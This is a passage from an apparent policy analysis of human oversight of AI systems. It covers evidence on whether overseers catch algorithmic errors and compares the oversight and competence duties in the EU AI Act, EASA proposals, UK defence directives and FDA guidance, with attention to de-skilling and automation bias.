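Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and concluded that requiring human oversight can do harm. The policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence suggests they often can't. Requiring oversight then makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable, and an agency may adopt it without fixing the flaws. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the operator, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

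Green proposes that, before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify that use, show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review. It should then monitor how often people override the algorithm, because the way they use it changes over time and differs between sites.

People sometimes catch an algorithm's errors in real work. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who screened calls to a child-welfare hotline using a risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is good evidence that oversight can work, but following wrong scores less often falls far short of reliably preventing harm.

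In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, and that people may be responsible for harm they cannot prevent. They propose specifying what oversight consists of and judging it by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

One account divides oversight into three layers. In the real-time layer, a radiologist might correct an AI-generated report before it affects a patient. In the systemic layer, a designer might monitor many cases for drift and retrain the model. In the compliance layer, a hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to require retraining. Oversight can also succeed in three increasingly demanding ways. A person may take over when the AI fails, may detect and correct its errors, or may work with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. A safety case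 should specify which of these it claims, because evidence that a person can take over smoothly doesn't show that they would notice a wrong output.

According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring works only if the right information is available and people notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervention works only if people are capable of acting and the action is feasible at the time. These five conditions match most of the seven premises. None of them directly covers whether the system is still the one people were trained on, though the systemic layer should detect a change.

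Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who was responsible for each task showed that two designated overseers might each leave the work to the other. The template is worth using because a hospital could find a gap like that in one afternoon meeting. But the four exercises tested whether the template was practical and helpful, not whether oversight designed with it prevents more harm. A completed template could even make a flawed system seem legitimate, the danger Green warns about, if reviewers accept it in place of trial results.

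Some systems may need safeguards besides oversight, however well an organisation designs it. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI agents interact, and that such systems might need limits built in before deployment. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that AI agents require more than humans in the loop. They discuss steering agents and auditing the agents' work afterwards, as well as monitoring in real time.

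Green's objection is strongest against a rule that requires only that a person be present. It is much weaker against a safety case that reviewers can reject, provided they are willing to conclude that the person isn't an effective safeguard. They can test how much the case depends on her by first assuming that she catches none of the system's errors. If an aid misses ten of every 100 cancers, all ten would then go undetected. About six would go undetected if radiologists searched as they did with AI in Taib and colleagues' experiment, and about three if they searched as they did without it. If the hospital can accept only three missed cancers per 100, it has to show that its radiologists search as well with the aid as without it, or have someone read the images without seeing the aid's marks.

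## What standards and laws require

Many laws and standards contain duties about the people who work with AI, but few require a hospital to prove that its radiologists search scans as well with an AI aid as without it. They differ in which roles they cover, what evidence about people they require, and whether anyone must show that competence lasts. Some are law, some bind only one ministry's projects, and others are drafts or advice.

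### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system and a deployer uses one. The strictest rules cover high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or acts as a safety component in certain regulated products.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act concerns AI literacy and isn't limited to high-risk systems. Its original wording, which applied from February 2025, required providers and deployers to ensure, "to their best extent", a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems for them. It set no syllabus or test. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with a requirement that governments and the Commission encourage AI literacy. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, so employers should check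 the amended text rather than guides to the original.

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act cover high-risk systems and don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). A mammography aid would normally fall into the second group because it is a medical device.

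Article 14 of the EU AI Act puts the duty mainly on the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on it too much. Awareness is a weak protection, since crews in a study by Skitka and colleagues who had learned about automation bias were no better at noticing what the system hadn't flagged.

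For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Separate checks are useful, but both people may make the same error if they are looking at the same poor photograph.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A hospital that wants to learn from cancers that both the aid and the radiologist missed in a screening programme has to keep its logs for longer, because those cancers may take more than six months to cause symptoms.

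### EASA's proposals for aviation

Most of the EU AI Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft. Article 108 instead requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 into account when it makes aviation rules. EASA responded to that section with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

Section 2 includes Article 14 but not Article 26, so the aviation proposal starts from the duty to design for human oversight but not the duty to assign competent people to do it. Aviation already regulates competence through licences, and EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking include the regulations on aircrew and on air traffic controllers' licences. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), a second proposal, planned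 for 2026, will apply the general framework to each area of aviation. Any rule on keeping pilots or controllers in practice would fit better in that second proposal.

NPA 2025-07 is not yet binding, and EASA still described it as a proposal in September 2026. The agency's concept paper is guidance, and EASA notes that even Issue 02, from 2024, isn't "definitive or detailed". Its human factors chapter covers explanations, human-AI teamwork, styles of interaction, and the management of errors and failures. Under two of its objectives, the system should strengthen the user's situation awareness and be able to request a cross-check from the user when procedures require one.

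Issue 02 also deals with loss of skill, which Article 14 leaves out. Slides by Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, set several of the paper's objectives beside articles of the AI Act:

- ET-07, "competency gap": the applicant identifies new skills that users will need and any gaps in their training.
- ET-08, "risk of de-skilling": the applicant assesses whether users will lose skills and reduces the risk through training.
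- ORG-07: the organisation adapts its training to AI.

The slides also move overreliance from the ethics objectives to the human factors objectives. They describe planned rules, so the final specifications may treat these subjects differently.

ET-08 addresses skill loss more directly than anything else in these instruments, but the applicant has to assess the risk before pilots have years of experience with the system. The applicant is usually the company seeking approval for the system, and it may not employ the pilots. It could predict the loss, recommend training and never find out whether the training worked. The airline would be better placed to measure skill in service.

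EASA published the proposed Issue 03 in June 2026. It builds on these objectives and adds further AI techniques and Level 3 systems. EASA calls it a "vector of exploration" and plans a consolidation phase. An operation with no person involved doesn't need a pilot who stays in practice, but one with a remote person may need that person's skills at short notice.

EASA has told Halldale that organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. The indicators are for AI systems, but a regulator could ask for the same three things about the people who supervise them. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), a position paper from two pilots' associations, calls for training that preserves core pilot competencies. Pilots have an interest in keeping their role, but the request is consistent with what Casner and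 colleagues found about pilots flying without automation.

There may be time to gather evidence first. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA doesn't expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035.

### Defence directives and advice

The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so defence ministries write their own rules. In the UK, the main one is the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, a directive from November 2024. It binds the ministry's staff and applies to suppliers through their contracts. The directive uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for good practice.

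Projects must involve users, including operators, maintainers and support personnel, in development and testing. They must write human factors requirements with acceptance criteria, which could include a minimum share of errors that people catch. They must also analyse how the system divides tasks between people and AI in every mode, and what part people play in keeping it safe. Projects should plan for staff numbers and skills, and consider trust calibration when deciding what training users need, but neither is required.

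The directive calls it "essential" for training to cover unusual cases that stress the team and "trigger reversionary ways of working", meaning a return to working without the AI. People lose this practice when a system does the routine work. But "essential" isn't one of the two defined words, so a project manager could dispute whether such training is compulsory.

The directive makes leaders responsible for ensuring that staff "maintain appropriate competencies". This is the clearest requirement for lasting competence among the instruments covered here. But the directive sets no test of competence and no interval for checking it, and it requires training and supervision only "until sufficient competence is acquired". An operator who qualified three years ago and has since watched the AI do the work could satisfy the training and supervision rule without being able to take over.

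The MOD acknowledges in a cover note that JSP 936 is in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools are still in development. A team that can't meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. The MOD has committed to reviewing the directive at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026.

JSP 936 also requires projects that acquire military capability to follow JSP 912, the directive on human factors integration. JSP 912 covers more groups of people than most AI rules because it includes trainers. But the MOD notes that neither JSP 912 nor its associated defence standard specifically addresses AI. A team could describe the expected operators accurately at the start of a project and still overlook how five years of working with the AI would change them.

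The US Defense Department's 2024 guidance on testing human-systems integration for AI advises test planners to test the person and the AI together, using measures such as workload, usability and trust. A programme can follow the guidance before fielding a system and still have no evidence about how the system's operators perform two years later.

The human factors annex to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) is a case study and imposes no requirements. It describes a hypothetical soldier on only her third field mission with an AI-enabled drone. Jamming may cut her connection during the final approach to an enemy vehicle, so she has to decide whether to let the drone finish the attack alone. The drone can't tell friendly vehicles from hostile ones, and she can't stop it once she loses the signal.

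The annex calls for operators to learn the system's limits and the consequences of switching on the autonomous mode. For instance, they need to know whether a drone that loses its target will look for the same one or choose another. When a new version behaves differently, they need training to update their expectations. Their competence helps only before the signal fails, which is why the European Defence Agency describes a "human-before-the-loop" approach, with rules of engagement and recovery actions settled in advance. A safety case that relied on the operator to abort the attack after the signal fails would not hold, however well the operator had trained.

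### US rules for medical devices

US regulations require manufacturers of many medical devices to show that the device meets its users' needs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how to do this in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it must satisfy the agency another way. Users may include clinicians, patients and the people who install, clean, maintain or repair the device.

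The manufacturer identifies critical tasks, in which a mistake could cause serious harm, and watches representative users perform them under realistic conditions. The FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct user group. A sample of this size is meant for finding design faults and is too small to establish a low error rate. If one user in ten would make a particular mistake, there is a 21% chance that none of the 15 will make it (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). Even if all 15 succeed at a task, the most that can be concluded with 95% confidence is that the success rate is at least about 82%.

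Because people forget, the guidance recommends a gap between training the participants and testing them, which may be an hour in some cases and one or more days in others. Testing after such a gap can show whether a nurse remembers how to set up a pump, but not whether an endoscopist still searches thoroughly after a year with a polyp detector.

Since 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA. The plan describes future modifications, how the manufacturer will test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, it might retrain a mammography aid on images from a new scanner, provided the new version passes the tests in the plan.

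The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, also covers how manufacturers will tell users about updates. This helps the maintainer and the instructor, who otherwise might not know that anything has changed. But if manufacturers test only the device under such a plan, a more accurate update could pass even though the user and device perform worse together, as in Bansal and colleagues' example. To catch that, the manufacturer would have to test the new version with people who were used to the old one.

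### The instruments compared

The table gives the position in October 2026.

| Instrument | Status | Roles it covers | Evidence about people | Must competence be shown to last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Law, amended in July 2026 | Staff and others who operate or use AI | None specified | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | People assigned to oversee high-risk systems | No specific test; the deployer judges competence | Arguably implied, but no test or interval |
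| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed | People who use or supervise the system | A design that lets them understand its limits and intervene | Not settled; a second proposal is due |
| EASA concept paper | Advisory; Issue 03 is a draft | Users, and organisations that train them | Assessment of skill gaps and de-skilling | An aim, but no test or interval |
| JSP 936 | Binding within the MOD | Operators, maintainers, support staff | User testing, acceptance criteria, analysis of shared tasks | Leaders are responsible, but no test or interval |
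| JSP 912 | Binding in MOD acquisition | Operators, maintainers, trainers, support staff | Human factors risks and requirements | Nothing specific to AI |
| US defence test guidance | Advisory | Mainly operators | Tests of person and AI together | No |
| European Defence Agency annex | Advisory | Operators, their teams, commanders | None | Training should follow system changes |
| FDA human factors guidance | Advisory | Clinicians, patients, installers, maintainers | Observed tests, at least 15 people per group | For hours or days after training |
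| FDA planned-change rules | Law, with advisory guidance | Users affected by a change | Mainly tests of the device | No |

Operators appear in every row, but the people who maintain, train and support the systems are covered unevenly. The two UK directives and the FDA's human factors guidance count maintainers as users. The AI Act requires providers to state what maintenance a high-risk system needs and how often, but it has no equivalent of Article 26 for the competence of maintainers.

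The standards and laws cover labellers less directly than other roles. The Act treats labelling as an operation on data, JSP 936 recommends accurate labels, and EASA suggests that authorities find out how applicants labelled their datasets. An organisation could satisfy all of these without recording who the labellers were, how long their shifts lasted or whether they worked from a model's suggestions.

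Most of the evidence in the fourth column dates from before a system enters service. A good test at that stage can reveal a design fault, such as a confusing stop control, on the first day. But automation bias and lost skill may develop later, when the people who took part in the test have become used to the system.

### Who keeps the overseer competent?

Critics of the AI Act can fairly say that it requires competent overseers without explaining how they stay competent once AI does the routine work. A lawyer might answer that Article 26 already covers this, because the duty to use people with the necessary competence has no end date. A hospital would therefore breach it if a radiologist lost that competence and continued to oversee the AI aid.

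Whether a radiologist has the "necessary" competence to oversee an AI aid depends on what that word means. She might understand the aid's stated limits, read its scores correctly and know how to override it, but no longer recognise a faint tumour without its marks. She would have most of the abilities listed in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The list also includes detecting "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and the aid's failure to mark a cancer could count as one of these. On that reading she isn't competent, but the hospital would have to test her to find out.

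Following technical standards may not be enough to show that the hospital's choice of overseers complies with Article 26. Under Article 40, if a provider follows the EU's harmonised standards, its system is presumed to meet the requirements in Section 2. Article 26 is in Section 3, so the presumption doesn't cover it.

A provider could also use its instructions to require that staff take an unaided test every year, with retraining for anyone who falls below a stated score. The instructions must describe the human oversight measures, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions. Few providers have much reason to require such a test, though, because a product that needs regular staff testing looks more expensive than a competitor's that doesn't.

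### Flexible duties or measurable ones?

Flexible duties suit a law that covers many kinds of work. An endoscopist, a recruiter and a person who monitors a power grid need different skills, and no single score could measure them all. A fixed number of hours or cases may also be the wrong requirement. Requiring regular unaided practice might have changed nothing for the Polish endoscopists' patients, since the endoscopists already had plenty of it.

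Small employers may lack the cases or staff to run a proper test, and people may prepare for the test instead of the job. The MOD warns against duplicating existing processes and wants its teams to learn by doing, so that the directive doesn't hold back research and development.

The main argument for measurable duties is that an inspector can't check "necessary competence" without some idea of what it means. A hospital can show a genuine training certificate and job description even if its radiologists miss most of what their AI aid misses. Organisations may underinvest in skill if left to decide for themselves, as in Gan and Gan's model. A measurable duty also protects the overseer, since a hospital that has to record her time and training can't so easily blame her for a failure it should have foreseen.

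In other fields, rules already set minimum amounts of practice for airline pilots and reactor operators, and UN Regulation No. 157 gives drivers at least ten seconds to respond in most cases. These figures may be imperfect, but regulators can check them and change them when better evidence arrives.

Legislators could combine the two by requiring each deployer to choose and justify its own measure. The deployer would specify which errors its people have to catch, the share they must catch, how often it will test them and what it will do if they fall short. An inspector could challenge a low target or a missing test, and legislators wouldn't have to set a number for every profession.

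Testing a radiologist on mammograms looks fairly quick. At 25 seconds an image set, she could read 100 cases with cancer and 100 without in about 83 minutes. If she found 70 of the cancers, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way. The test would be too imprecise to detect a small loss of skill, but it would detect a fall like the one Taib and colleagues observed, from 71% to 39%. The hospital would first have to collect suitable cases, probably with other hospitals.

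The same duty would be much harder to meet for someone who supervises AI agents across many kinds of office work. Her tasks change from week to week and often have no agreed right answer, so a pass mark would be arbitrary until researchers work out what a fair test of the job would contain.
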